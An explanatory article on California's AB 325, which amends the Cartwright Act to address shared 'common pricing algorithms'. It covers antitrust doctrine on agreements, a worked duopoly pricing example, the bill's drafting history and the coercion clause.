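# California's AB 325: Shared Pricing Algorithms Under Antitrust Law

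## Price fixing, pricing software and the need to prove an agreement

Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325) is a California law about pricing methods, mostly software, that businesses share with their competitors. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and amended the Cartwright Act of 1907, the state's main antitrust law. AB 325 defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or a commercial term. A commercial term is a condition of sale other than price, such as availability or level of service. Sharing a common pricing algorithm remains legal in itself. According to a law firm's summary, Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a business breaks the new provisions if it uses or distributes the algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or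 while coercing others to adopt its recommendations. AB 325 also changed what a plaintiff must allege in an antitrust complaint.

Plaintiffs have already sued over pricing tools for apartments, hotels and health insurance, mostly under federal law. Much of the argument in such cases is about whether the competitors agreed with one another or each decided alone, a question that predates the software.

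### What the two statutes forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal statute of 1890, covers every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1*). The Cartwright Act is similar but uses older terms. It outlaws trusts, which Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 16720* defines as "a combination of capital, skill or acts by two or more persons" for purposes such as raising a price, cutting production or preventing competition. Both provisions require at least two actors, so neither applies to a seller that doubles its price on its own. "Agreement" is the usual shorthand for all these forms of joint action.

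The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines price fixing as an agreement among competitors, whether written, verbal or inferred from conduct, to raise, lower, maintain or stabilize prices. Whoever brings the case must still prove that agreement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cartwright Act* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators while AB 325 was pending, explains that a complaint under the Cartwright Act must allege the formation and operation of a conspiracy, a wrongful act done under it, and resulting damage. A plaintiff who proves the case can recover three times the loss, and knowing participation in the conspiracy is a crime.

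On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1776, the COMPETE Act, which extends the Cartwright Act to single firms that monopolize a market, so a violation will no longer always require two actors. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, and only the Attorney General and district attorneys, not private plaintiffs, can enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines “Monopolization”* (2026). Hovenkamp (2026) points out in *What is in California’s “Compete Act”?* that the challenger must still show substantial market power. Ten mid-sized landlords who charge similar rents, none of them dominant, would probably fall outside the new law.

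Courts have read both older statutes to permit reasonable restraints, according to the notes to a California model jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 3404. Horizontal Restraints*. Read literally, the statutes would prohibit much ordinary business cooperation. To decide whether a restraint is reasonable, courts apply the rule of reason, a sometimes long inquiry in which they weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Under the framework the California Supreme Court set out in *Cipro*, as Morrison Foerster outlines it, the plaintiff first shows an anticompetitive purpose or effect, and the defendant answers with procompetitive justifications. The plaintiff must then prove that less restrictive means would have brought the same benefits.

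Some agreements are per se illegal, which means they are unlawful without proof of market power or actual harm to competition. Price fixing between competitors is the standard example, and an article from the State Bar of California puts agreements to divide up customers or markets in the same class. The FTC warns that once a plaintiff proves a plain price-fixing agreement, the defendants have no defense, even if they argue that the prices were reasonable or that they were trying to prevent cut-throat competition. Cleary Gottlieb reads California law as applying the same rule when competitors fix prices through an algorithm. A defendant has usually lost the case once the agreement is proved, and most of the litigation over pricing software is about whether there was an agreement.

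### Why parallel prices are lawful

Competitors often charge the same price, or change prices on the same day, without agreeing on anything. Lawyers call this parallel conduct. It can happen because sellers are responding to the same event, such as a drought that raises wheat prices or a jump in crude oil that raises gasoline prices.

Harder cases arise when sellers watch each other and raise prices together with no such cause. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, a speech she gave as acting chairman of the FTC, illustrated this with three gas stations around the only stoplight in a desert town in 1970. Every Monday at six in the morning, one owner raises his posted price by five cents, then lowers it again at ten. He never speaks to the other two about it. If they eventually match his increase and all three keep the higher price, drivers pay more,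 but nobody has violated the antitrust laws. Ohlhausen's reason is that a court has no sensible order to make, because it cannot tell a station to ignore the sign across the road without drifting into price regulation. The analysis changes if the owner discusses prices with the other stations, because they are then no longer deciding separately.

California follows the same rule, and its leading case also concerns gasoline. Theresa Aguilar sued nine oil companies on behalf of some 24 million consumers, alleging a conspiracy over the cleaner-burning fuel that state regulations required from 1996. The companies' prices for this fuel had risen more or less together, going up quickly and coming down slowly. In *Aguilar v. Atlantic Richfield Co*, an opinion by Mosk (2001), the California Supreme Court upheld judgment for the companies without a trial. Mosk reasoned that in a market with a few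 large sellers, each must take account of how the others will react, so their decisions can depend on one another and still be made independently. Evidence that the companies had the motive, opportunity and means to conspire supported only speculation that they had done so. A plaintiff also needs further facts that point toward an agreement, which are called plus factors.

### A market with two sellers

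A small worked example shows why sellers who could lawfully drift upward together so often fail to, and why an agreement is worth something to them. Two sellers each have a unit cost of 10. Each sells 70 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. With *p* for a seller's own price and *r* for the rival's, its profit is

(*p* − 10) × (70 − 2*p* + *r*)

For any given *r*, this is largest at *p* = (90 + *r*) / 4. If both sellers price this way, they settle at 30, since (90 + 30) / 4 = 30, and each sells 40 units and earns 800. If they instead choose one price together, each sells 70 − *p* units and earns (*p* − 10) × (70 − *p*), which is largest at a price of 40. Each then sells 30 units and earns 900. Buyers pay a third more per unit and get 60 units instead of 80.

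The table gives one seller's profit at three prices of its own.

| Seller's own price | Rival charges 30 | Rival charges 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 32.50 | 787.50 | 1,012.50 |
| 40 | 600 | 900 |

A price of 40 is not the best choice in either column. If the rival charges 40, a seller does best by charging 32.50, which earns it 1,012.50 and leaves the rival with 675. The rival's best response to 32.50 is about 30.63, the best response to that is about 30.16, and both prices are soon back near 30. Raising the price first is also unattractive, because a seller who raises to 40 alone earns 600.

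Whether a price change is profitable also depends on how long each situation lasts. A leader gives up 200 for every week it stands alone at 40 and gains 100 for every week the rival matches it, so it needs two matched weeks to recover the loss from one week alone. The man with the ladder limited this risk to four hours. A seller that undercuts its rival earns an extra 112.50 a week until the rival notices and responds. Once both are back at 30, it earns 100 a week less than if it had stayed at 40. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile if the discount stays secret for months, but not if the rival notices within days.

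Each seller therefore wants assurance that its rival will also raise its price and that any discount will quickly be discovered. A phone call could provide the first assurance, but unlawfully. In Ohlhausen's town, the stations' big signs lawfully provide both, but only because the fuel is identical, each sale is small, there are few stations and every price is visible. She argued that coordination will generally fail if any one of these conditions is missing. An express agreement can sustain coordination where watching competitors' prices is not enough.

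A parallel price increase in the same market also proves little about whether the sellers agreed. If both sellers' unit cost rises from 10 to 13, the competitive price rises from 30 to 32 for both on the same day, even though neither has considered charging 40.

### How a pricing tool works

Someone who sets prices by hand takes in new information, works out what it means for the business, and decides whether to raise or lower prices. A pricing tool goes through the same steps faster and with more variables.

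The first step is data. The user's own records supply past prices, sales, costs, and unsold stock or vacancies. The vendor may add seasonal patterns and competitor data, which it can collect from public listings or receive from its other customers. (Prices that a seller tailors to individual customers from their personal data are a different issue, price discrimination, which the FTC commissioner McSweeny (2017), in *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, listed separately from collusion.)

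The software uses the data to estimate demand, meaning how much the user would sell at each price. In the two-seller market, this would mean estimating the formula "70 minus twice my price plus the rival's" from old sales records, since no real seller can look it up. The software then searches for the price that best serves a goal, such as profit, revenue or occupancy, within the user's limits, and recommends it. A person then accepts or overrides the recommendation, though some users let the software post prices automatically.

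A pricing tool's recommendations depend heavily on whose profit it is set to maximize. A seller whose tool maximizes only that seller's profit competes vigorously, because the tool will recommend 30 against a rival at 30 and 32.50 against a rival at 40. If one vendor serves both sellers and sets the software to maximize their combined profit, it will recommend 40 to each. If each seller knows that the other gets the same advice, each has less reason to fear being the only one charging 40. And if the vendor receives records of actual sales, it can detect secret discounts that don't appear on a roadside sign. Such a tool could give the sellers much of the assurance they lacked.

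A seller who expects its rival to accept a shared tool's recommended price of 40 can still override the recommendation, charge 32.50 and earn more for a time. Whether the tool keeps prices up therefore depends heavily on how often users accept its recommendations and what happens to those who don't.

### From a firm's own tool to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy

The law treats a firm that runs its own pricing tool much as it treats the owner who watches signs from his lawn chair. Ohlhausen compared such software to a pair of binoculars. The software may make tacit coordination easier, and regulators may consider that when they review a merger, but antitrust law does not stop a firm from studying its market. AB 325 does not cover a business's proprietary tool if it uses only that business's own data.

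When competitors share a pricing tool that runs on public data, their use of a common vendor looks more suspicious than their use of the data. Aguilar's evidence included the oil companies' exchange of price, output and capacity information through the Oil Price Information Service, an independent company. Mosk held that this did not even imply collusion, and quoted a 1925 U.S. Supreme Court decision for the point that well-informed trade is no less competitive. He acknowledged that conspirators can misuse such information. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that by mid-2025, federal courts had dismissed suits over pricing software where the inputs were public and the users had not bound themselves to follow the recommendations. These dismissals are not a safe harbor under AB 325, which has no express exemption for public competitor data, as Cleary Gottlieb notes. A tool that runs on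 such data can still be a common pricing algorithm, but the plaintiff must also prove the agreement or the coercion.

Shared tools that pool nonpublic data from competitors have drawn the most concern. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025), an analysis of a separate and stricter bill, describes the typical design, in which landlords provide confidential rents and occupancy levels and the vendor's software uses them to recommend prices to each landlord. Antitrust lawyers' model for this is the hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors who never meet coordinate through a common intermediary. The intermediary is the hub, its separate dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and the understanding among the competitors is the rim.

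Ohlhausen offered a simple test for such arrangements, which is to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing strategies from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, she concluded, "it probably isn't ok for an algorithm to do it either". The U.S. Department of Justice had likewise treated the medium as irrelevant in 1993, when it pursued a group of airlines for signaling fares to each other through a shared reservation system.

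The test shows that using software does not make a conspiracy lawful. It is less useful for deciding whether the competitors agreed with one another, which is the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Her hypothetical assumes that every firm gives Bob its strategy and that Bob sets out to maximize prices across the industry, but it leaves open what each firm knew about the others. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded the concern that a business might give its data to a vendor and follow the advice without realizing that it was taking part in a shared scheme, in which case there would be no conspiracy to punish. Sharing an adviser is not enough to prove an agreement either. The oil companies in *Aguilar* had used the same consultants, and Mosk found nothing sinister in this because few consultants had the expertise, each company had demanded confidentiality, and no evidence suggested that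 anyone had breached it. He accepted that a consultant could serve as a "conduit" for a conspiracy, but the plaintiff has to show that the consultant in the case actually did so.

Separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high present the opposite difficulty, since there is no Bob. Each seller buys or builds its own program, which uses reinforcement learning: it tries out prices, records the profit, and shifts toward the prices that have earned the most. Suppose one program learns to respond to any undercutting by charging 30 for a while. The other program's records will then show that charging 32.50 brings a high profit once and low profits afterwards, and both may settle near 40. Buyers lose as much as they would to a cartel, but no person has promised anything to a competitor, so the ordinary rule on parallel conduct applies. Scholars raised this possibility in the 2010s, and McSweeny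 warned of coordination without an agreement in the traditional sense. AB 325 does not appear to close this gap. The Senate Judiciary Committee, describing the June 2025 version of the bill, understood it to cover a single algorithm that makes recommendations to several businesses, but not separate products that happen to use the same data.

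## What AB 325 forbids and how the bill was narrowed

AB 325 adds two sections to California's Business and Professions Code (California Legislature, *AB-325 Cartwright Act*, 2025). Section 16729 contains two prohibitions and their definitions. Section 16756.1 concerns what an antitrust complaint must allege, and it applies to every claim under the Cartwright Act, including those that don't involve software. Governor Newsom signed the bill on October 6, 2025, and it became Chapter 338 of that year's statutes.

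Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the majority leader of the State Assembly, introduced a much stricter bill in January 2025. It would have outlawed any pricing tool that drew on competitors' nonpublic data, whether or not the users had agreed on anything. Legislators amended the bill seven times and dropped that ban. The final version defines a shared pricing tool very broadly, but its two prohibitions are fairly narrow.

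### What counts as a common pricing algorithm

The full definition, in section 16729(d)(3), covers "any methodology" that two or more persons share and that uses competitor data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence" prices or commercial terms. The law firm Pillsbury calls this definition "sweeping", though some parts are broader than others.

The word "methodology" covers much more than artificial intelligence. The text mentions computers and software only as examples, so a printed formula could qualify. If a trade association sent its members a worksheet telling them to average three rivals' prices and add 2 percent, any two members who priced by it would be using a common pricing algorithm. The same would be true of customers who followed a pricing method from Ohlhausen's "guy named Bob". Until April 2025 the bill covered only a "computational process".

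The definition requires shared use, which excludes much ordinary pricing software. If a supermarket chain builds a program that reads every rival's website each morning and adjusts the chain's prices in response, the program falls outside the definition as long as nobody else uses it. Assembly staff wrote in a September 2025 floor analysis, collected in CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025), that businesses with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected".

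On its face, the text does not require the users to compete with one another, so a vendor that runs a custom-built program for a single client might count as a second user. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded Aguiar-Curry's commitment to keep working on the definition so that it would not cover "bespoke algorithms", which gives a court some reason not to count the vendor.

The Legislature did not define "competitor data" or exempt public data, so prices on a website or a roadside sign count. The Assembly staff explained that public data can also enable collusion when competitors process it in similar ways. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight (2026), California's watchdog for fuel markets, quoted the bill's definition of "common pricing algorithm" in a letter to gasoline businesses, whose competitors post their prices on roadside signs.

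The definition excludes any tool that uses no competitor data, no matter how many businesses share it. Capitol Weekly's *AB 325*, a news article from the week of the Senate vote, gives the example of a rule that rounds prices to the nearest 99 cents. The article attributes the exclusion to rounding being standard business practice, but the better reason is that rounding requires no knowledge of other businesses' prices.

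A harder case is a model that a vendor trained on fifty shops' pooled sales records but that takes in only one shop's figures when it recommends a price. Early drafts covered tools that used, incorporated or were "trained with" competitors' nonpublic data, but the enacted definition keeps only "uses". A vendor could argue that its finished model no longer uses anyone else's records. A plaintiff would answer that those records shaped every recommendation, and that "otherwise influence" is broad enough to cover this. The plaintiff probably has the better argument, because the April rewrite that removed "trained with" also expressly included processes "derived from machine learning".

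The definition covers advice on prices as well as control over them. A vendor's product can therefore meet it even if customers make the final decision, although their freedom to decide matters a great deal to whether they have agreed on anything. The phrase "otherwise influence" might even cover a dashboard that charts rivals' prices and recommends nothing. But courts often read a catch-all phrase in light of the specific words before it, and here that reading could require something closer to steering a price than to reporting one. The January draft expressly exempted news reports, narrative industry reports and general survey results that revealed no competitor's underlying data, but the enacted text has no such exemption.

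Senate staff misquoted the definition in two floor analyses, writing "computer data" where the bill has "competitor data". The misquoted wording would extend the definition to nearly any shared pricing program.

### Prices, pay and the businesses covered

AB 325 defines "price" as money or any other thing of value expected, required or given in payment for a product or service, including compensation paid to employees and independent contractors. Two hospitals that compete for nurses and use the same salary-setting tool could therefore be sharing a common pricing algorithm, if the tool draws on what other hospitals pay. The harm would be wages that are too low rather than prices that are too high.

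The definition of "commercial term" covers the level of service, availability and output, "without limitation". It therefore covers a tool that recommends how much to supply without mentioning a price. In the two-seller market described earlier, each seller supplied 40 units at the competitive price and 30 at the joint one, so a tool that recommended supplying 30 units would have the same effect on buyers as one that recommended the joint price. An early draft also listed rebates and discounts, which the Legislature removed in April 2025. The deletion is unlikely to help a defendant, because the same amendment made the list open-ended and a discount is part of what a buyer pays.

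To "distribute" an algorithm is to sell it, license it, provide access to it or make it available by any other means, including a subscription. This clearly covers vendors, and because the definition does not depend on payment, it also covers the trade association that gives its worksheet away.

"Person" keeps its existing Cartwright Act meaning, which includes corporations, firms, partnerships and associations. The word "includes" allows for individuals too, and the Act already provides for fining and imprisoning them. AB 325 excludes only the end consumer of a product or service, such as a traveler who compares fares on an app. Someone who buys tickets to resell them is not an end consumer, and the Senate Judiciary Committee expected the bill to cover the use of an algorithm to control a resale market.

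### Section 16729(a) requires an unlawful agreement

Section 16729(a) prohibits a business from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm "as part of" an agreement to restrain trade "in violation of this chapter", meaning the Cartwright Act. A plaintiff must prove that there was an agreement the Act already prohibits and that the algorithm was part of it. If three bakeries fix the price of bread by telephone and happen to use the same delivery-scheduling software, they have violated the Act but probably not this provision.

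Every paying customer has a contract with the vendor, but the contract violates antitrust law only if it restrains trade. A software license restrains very little if the customer may ignore the recommendations. In a May 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that courts usually apply the rule of reason to agreements between businesses at different levels of a market. It made an exception for price fixing, citing *Mailand v. Burckle*, a 1978 decision in which the California Supreme Court condemned price fixing between such businesses as well as between competitors. A license that required every customer to charge the vendor's price would therefore be much riskier than one that only gave advice.

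Suppose a vendor's tool recommends a price of 40 to both sellers in the two-seller market. If each subscribed for its own reasons and decides every week whether to follow the advice, they share a common pricing algorithm without violating section 16729(a). But if each told the vendor that it would charge 40 as long as the other did, and the vendor passed this on, they violate it, because they have an agreement and carry it out through the tool.

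Section 16729(c) preserves the rest of the Cartwright Act, so a business cannot defend itself against an ordinary price-fixing claim by showing that its tool falls outside the new definition. Using a tool that meets the definition also does not make an otherwise lawful arrangement unlawful, as these simplified cases show.

| Arrangement | Common pricing algorithm? | Violation of section 16729(a)? |
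|---|---|---|
| A chain's own program reads rivals' websites, and nobody else uses it | No, because there is one user | No |
| Two shops use the same cost-plus formula, with no competitor data | No | No |
| Ten shops subscribe to a tool that reads public prices, and each decides alone | Yes | No |
| Ten shops promise one another to follow that tool's recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| Two shops buy different tools that read the same public prices | Probably not | No |

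The coercion clause, section 16729(b), is a separate route to liability and has no equivalent requirement of an agreement in its wording.

### Whether section 16729(a) changes the law

Section 16729(a) may add little to existing law if the agreement must already be unlawful. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the Cartwright Act already covered conspiracies carried out through an algorithm, and it described the new provision as a clarification. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who supported the bill, said that it "simply makes it clear" that algorithmic price fixing is as illegal as the traditional kind. Mondaq's legal commentary *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* concludes that the law may not in practice extend the range of violations at all, because a violation requires conspiracy or coercion.

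Others treat the provision as new law. *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, lists two new Cartwright Act violations, one under each clause. The Legislative Counsel, who drafts bills for California's legislators, wrote in the digest at the head of the enacted text that AB 325 would "expand the scope of activities prohibited by the Cartwright Act".

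The digest is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Legislative Counsel was explaining why the bill as a whole would affect local budgets, as any expansion of a crime can, and the coercion clause alone could account for that expansion. Paul Weiss may also mean only that the bill adds a violation on paper, which a new clause can do without making any new conduct illegal.

Courts prefer not to read a provision as having no effect, and section 16729(a) can have some effect without making more agreements unlawful. It names distributors, so a vendor will find it hard to argue that the Act applies only to businesses that set their own prices. It also settles that pay and service levels are covered, and that a recommendation can be enough. Defendants might have contested each of these points before 2026. The wording doesn't change the law on whether there was an agreement, which is the question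 that decides most cases.

### From a data ban to a shared-tool ban

Much of the uncertainty about what AB 325 means comes from people reading one draft's language into another. The table follows the main versions.

| Version (2025) | What the bill would have prohibited | Need to prove an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Using or distributing a tool built on nonpublic competitor data | No, and courts would presume one if others in the market shared the tool |
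| March 10 | The same, plus sharing a tool that ran on any other data | No |
| April 24 | Distributing a tool for shared pricing, or using one that the user knew or should have known another business used | No |
| May 29 | Use or distribution under an agreement, use with reason to know of a price-fixing scheme, or coercion | Only for the first |
| June 19 | Use or distribution under an unlawful agreement, or coercion | Yes, except for coercion |
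| August 29 | The same, with a new definition of the tool | Yes, except for coercion |
| September 5 | The same, with coercion tied to the algorithm's own recommendation | Yes, except for coercion |

As introduced, *California Assembly Bill AB325* (California Legislature, 2025) banned any tool that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with" nonpublic competitor data. "Nonpublic" covered anonymized data and even information on a public website, if the site's terms of service prohibited using it. If a tool violated the ban and others in the same or a related market also used it, a court would presume that the defendant had made an unlawful agreement. A business that had neither developed nor distributed the tool could overcome the presumption, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it did not know, or could not reasonably have known, what the tool was doing. This is a much higher standard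 than the usual "more likely than not".

On March 10 Aguiar-Curry removed the presumptions and added a second ban, on sharing a pricing tool that used any other kind of data. In an April analysis that CalMatters reproduces, the Assembly Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the ban on nonpublic data applied regardless of the user's intent or knowledge or the effect on prices, even though the Cartwright Act had always required joint action. The committee defended the ban by arguing that competitors who feed data to one vendor are implicitly coordinating. Its example was a pending federal case against Agri Stats, a company that allegedly collected detailed prices, costs and production figures from meat processors and returned reports that let each compare itself with the others.

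The committee also suggested tying the second ban more explicitly to an agreement. The sponsors objected that direct evidence of an agreement is nearly impossible to find, and that the bill was meant to solve this problem. The committee said they were right, but two months later the bill required an agreement.

The bill became broader before it was narrowed. The April 24 version dropped the distinction between public and nonpublic data and introduced the phrase "common pricing algorithm". A user would have violated the law if it knew, or should have known, that another business was using the algorithm to price the same or similar products in California. For example, a bakery that saw a rival bakery on its pricing tool vendor's customer list would have been liable as soon as it used the tool to set prices, even if it never followed the rival's prices and its own prices fell. This version came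 closest to the ban on shared pricing tools that some descriptions still attribute to AB 325. Capitol Weekly in effect described the April bill when it wrote in September that two businesses "can't use the same algorithm software to set their prices".

The May 29 version changed the knowledge requirement so that the bakery would have been liable only if it knew, or should have known, that it was taking part in a price-fixing scheme. On June 19 Aguiar-Curry removed this test too, leaving the agreement clause and a shorter coercion clause. She also added the words "in violation of this chapter" to the agreement clause. Without them, a plaintiff could have argued that any agreement restraining trade was enough for liability, even one that the rule of reason would permit.

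### What the deletions imply

California courts generally hesitate to read into a statute language that the Legislature removed from the bill. A deletion is stronger evidence that the Legislature meant to reject what the words said when the reason for it is clear, since legislators sometimes delete words they think are redundant.

Because legislators removed the ban on using nonpublic data, using a tool built on rivals' confidential information is not in itself a violation. A plaintiff can still offer the data sharing as evidence of an agreement. That evidence may be persuasive, because a business does not ordinarily give its rents or sales figures to a company that serves its rivals unless it gets something in return. The bill no longer distinguishes between public and nonpublic data, so relying only on public data does not protect a business either.

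Removing the presumptions leaves the plaintiff with the burden of proving an agreement. This matters more because the Legislature had a milder alternative to consider. A working group of the California Law Revision Commission, which advises the Legislature on reforming state law, had suggested declaring that competitors act jointly when they knowingly use the same or similar pricing software that relies on nonpublic competitor information, a proposal the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described in its analysis. The group also suggested declaring that an agreement on the starting point for prices is per se illegal, even if the competitors end up charging different amounts. AB 325 contains neither declaration. Courts may still reach the same conclusions under the older provisions of the Act, but they cannot base them on AB 325.

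A defendant will argue that removing the "should know" test leaves careless users free of liability under section 16729(a). A plaintiff could reply that the test was redundant, because a business that joins a price-fixing scheme is already party to an agreement. But that is true only if the business knows about the scheme, not if it should have noticed and didn't. The defendant's reading is stronger, and it fits the general rule that a conspiracy needs participants who have in some sense committed themselves to it.

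The August 29 amendments also changed the definition of a common pricing algorithm. Since April, the bill had defined it as any process or rule that handled "the same or substantially similar data" and performed a substantially similar function. Read literally, this meant that two programs from unconnected vendors would have been one common pricing algorithm if both used the same public prices. That was hard to reconcile with the Senate Judiciary Committee's view that separate products fell outside the bill. The amendments replaced the similar-data requirement with a requirement that two or more persons use the algorithm. The new definition supports the committee's view much better, although two vendors that license the same formula from a third might still be supplying one "methodology" in two programs.

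Aguiar-Curry's final change, on September 5, limited the coercion clause to cases where someone is forced to adopt a price "recommended by the common pricing algorithm".

A May 29 amendment removed a clause that would have made each violator liable for all of the damage. The deletion probably means little because section 16729(c) leaves the Act's existing liability rules in place, though a defendant might take it to mean that it owes only its own share.

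The committee papers lag behind the amendments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of the bill's provisions, dated July 1, still includes the "should know" test, which an amendment removed on June 19. The last Assembly floor analysis, from September, still repeats business groups' objections to the term "nonpublic competitor data", which had been out of the bill since April. Both documents help show what legislators were trying to do, but they are unreliable descriptions of the enacted text.

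### The arguments and the votes

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the American Economic Liberties Project, Economic Security California Action and TechEquity Action. Labor unions, consumer groups and many pro-housing organizations supported it. Attorney General Bonta did too, and Capitol Weekly reported that it was the only bill of its kind he publicly endorsed that session.

In arguing for the bill, Aguiar-Curry blamed digital tools for raising the cost of food and housing. The sponsors stressed that software lets competitors coordinate without communicating directly, so plaintiffs rarely have a "smoking gun" when they file a complaint. Supporters said both that price fixing was already illegal and that the bill would close loopholes. These claims are consistent only if the loopholes were mostly in how plaintiffs prove a case, which is the part of the problem that section 16756.1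 addresses.

Lee Hepner, senior legal counsel at the American Economic Liberties Project, went further, telling Capitol Weekly that a common pricing algorithm deprives a business of its own pricing strategy, and that independent strategies drive prices down. This would justify restricting shared tools even without an agreement. It is a good argument for the April bill, but the enacted version allows businesses to give up their independent strategies, as long as they do so separately and nobody forces them.

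The main opposition came from a coalition of business groups. In a July 10 letter, *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry) Cartwright Act* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and sixteen other organizations, including associations of hotels, restaurants, hospitals, insurers and fuel retailers, objected to the June 19 version on several grounds.

Opponents called the bill unnecessary, because "collusion is collusion" and the law already prohibited it, but also said it would take away a valuable tool that makes prices more responsive, including by lowering them. These objections conflict, because if the agreement clause prohibits only what was already illegal, it takes no lawful tool from anyone. The Chamber's stronger point was about uncertainty. A business may give up a lawful tool if it cannot tell in advance whether it will have to defend a lawsuit over it, and a broad definition combined with an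 easier pleading standard makes such a suit more likely.

The Chamber argued that small businesses would suffer most, since they rely on these tools to compete with larger firms that have far more data. Senator Roger Niello, the vice chair of the Judiciary Committee, made the same argument to Capitol Weekly. The argument has some merit, because a national chain can build its own program, which has one user and falls outside the definition, while an independent shop has to subscribe to a tool that others also use. The shop breaks no law by subscribing, but a plaintiff looking for users of a common pricing algorithm would find the shop and not the chain. Small businesses were divided on the bill, and an advocacy group called Small Business Majority supported it.

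Niello also doubted that businesses always use such tools to find the highest price they can charge. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already given the traditional answer, quoting the California Supreme Court's view that a reasonable fixed price today may become an unreasonable one tomorrow. That answer applies only once someone has proved an agreement. Niello was talking about businesses that adopt a tool on their own, and in their case the price level is still a legitimate consideration.

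The opponents got much of what they wanted on drafting. They complained in their letter that the definition would cover completely distinct algorithms trained on similar data, and the August 29 amendment replaced it. They complained that the bill failed to connect coercion with a common pricing algorithm, and the September 5 amendment connected them. They also objected that coercion is not an antitrust concept at all, but this objection did not succeed.

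The Chamber had labeled the bill a "cost driver", its term for legislation that it says will make doing business more expensive. It removed the label after the Senate amendments, according to *California Legislature Passes AB 325 to Crack Down on Corporate Price Fixing*, a September 2025 press release from Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office. Senate staff still listed the Chamber as an opponent on September 8. The California Apartment Association, whose members include many users of rent-setting software, was listed in May as opposed unless the bill was amended, but did not appear on the later Senate lists.

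No committee recorded more than three votes against the bill. The Assembly passed it by 54 to 17 on June 2, when it still contained the "should know" test. The Senate passed the final, considerably narrower version by 29 to 9 on September 11, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day by 54 to 18.

### SB 295, SB 384 and SB 52

Three Senate bills introduced in the same session would have gone further. According to legislative committee summaries from mid-2025, none of them required proof of an agreement.

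| Bill and author | Market | Main prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 295 (Hurtado) | All | Using or distributing a pricing algorithm that uses, incorporates or was trained with competitor data |
| SB 384 (Wahab) | All | Using a "price-fixing algorithm" to set a price or supply level |
| SB 52 (Pérez) | Rental housing | Supplying a rent-setting algorithm for use by two or more landlords in one market, or using nonpublic competitor data in one |

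SB 295 resembled AB 325's early drafts but added requirements to disclose the use of pricing algorithms and give the Attorney General information about them. It followed SB 1154, a 2024 bill by the same author that died in the Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 384 at first covered software that analyzed price or supply data from several sources, including public databases. By May, its summary referred instead to competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data. SB 52 also began more broadly. It would have banned using an algorithmic device to set rents or occupancy levels for residential units and let tenants sue.

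Two landlords who send confidential rents to the same vendor, with no understanding between them, would have risked liability under SB 295 or SB 52. Under AB 325's section 16729(a), they do not, unless a plaintiff can show that their conduct amounts to an agreement. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that all three bills were pending before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 1, 2025. AB 325 became law three months later without their prohibitions, so a plaintiff who wants to rely on any of those prohibitions needs another statute.

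### Two claims that do not match the enacted text

The enacted text of AB 325 does not describe any of its provisions as "declaratory of existing law." The phrase comes from the January draft, where it applied only to the ban on tools that use nonpublic competitor data. It remained through the amendments of March 10 and April 9, but the April 24 amendments removed both the phrase and the ban. A complaint or brief that quotes the phrase as part of AB 325 is therefore mistaken.

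This matters because a statute that merely restates the law can apply to conduct from before it took effect, while one that changes the law normally applies only to later conduct. The deleted sentence would therefore help a plaintiff suing over prices from 2023, but it was doubtful even in the January draft. The Assembly Judiciary Committee acknowledged in April that no court, in California or elsewhere, had yet held that using an algorithm trained on nonpublic competitor data was per se illegal. The Senate committee's view that the Act already covered algorithmic conspiracies doesn't support the sentence either, because the sentence concerned a ban that required no conspiracy. For conduct before 2026, the safer course is to sue under the Act's older provisions, which prohibit price-fixing agreements by any method.

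The other mistaken claim is that AB 325 has a safe harbor for small businesses. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office said in its press release that the bill included safe harbors for "small businesses and consumers who unknowingly use these tools". The part about consumers is correct, since the definition of "person" excludes them. But the text does not exempt small businesses or mention business size. Drafts up to April 9 contained a defense for unknowing users, but large companies could have used it too, and it was removed on April 24.

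A small business that unknowingly uses a suspect tool has some protection, because it has probably not joined an agreement or coerced anyone. But without a safe harbor, it has no rule exempting it from liability. It must rely on the plaintiff failing to prove an agreement, which may not become clear until well into a lawsuit.

The same press release describes the Senate amendments as clarifying that liability applies "only when a business is forced to follow a common pricing algorithm". This is true only of the coercion clause. Businesses that willingly agree with their competitors to follow such an algorithm are liable under section 16729(a).

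## Coercing another business to adopt the algorithm's price

A business can violate section 16729(b) without agreeing on anything with its competitors. The clause applies to anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm and "coerces another person to set or adopt" a price or commercial term that the algorithm recommends (Counsel Stack, *California § 16729*, 2026). The price or term must be for "the same or similar products or services" in California. Legislators did not define coercion, which causes most of the uncertainty about the clause.

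### The elements of section 16729(b)

The clause covers users of a common pricing algorithm as well as vendors. The bill's sponsors gave the Senate Judiciary Committee the example of a wholesaler pressuring a retailer. The defendant must do the coercing itself, so if a hotel chain bullies a smaller hotel into following a shared tool's prices, the vendor has not violated this clause merely by supplying both.

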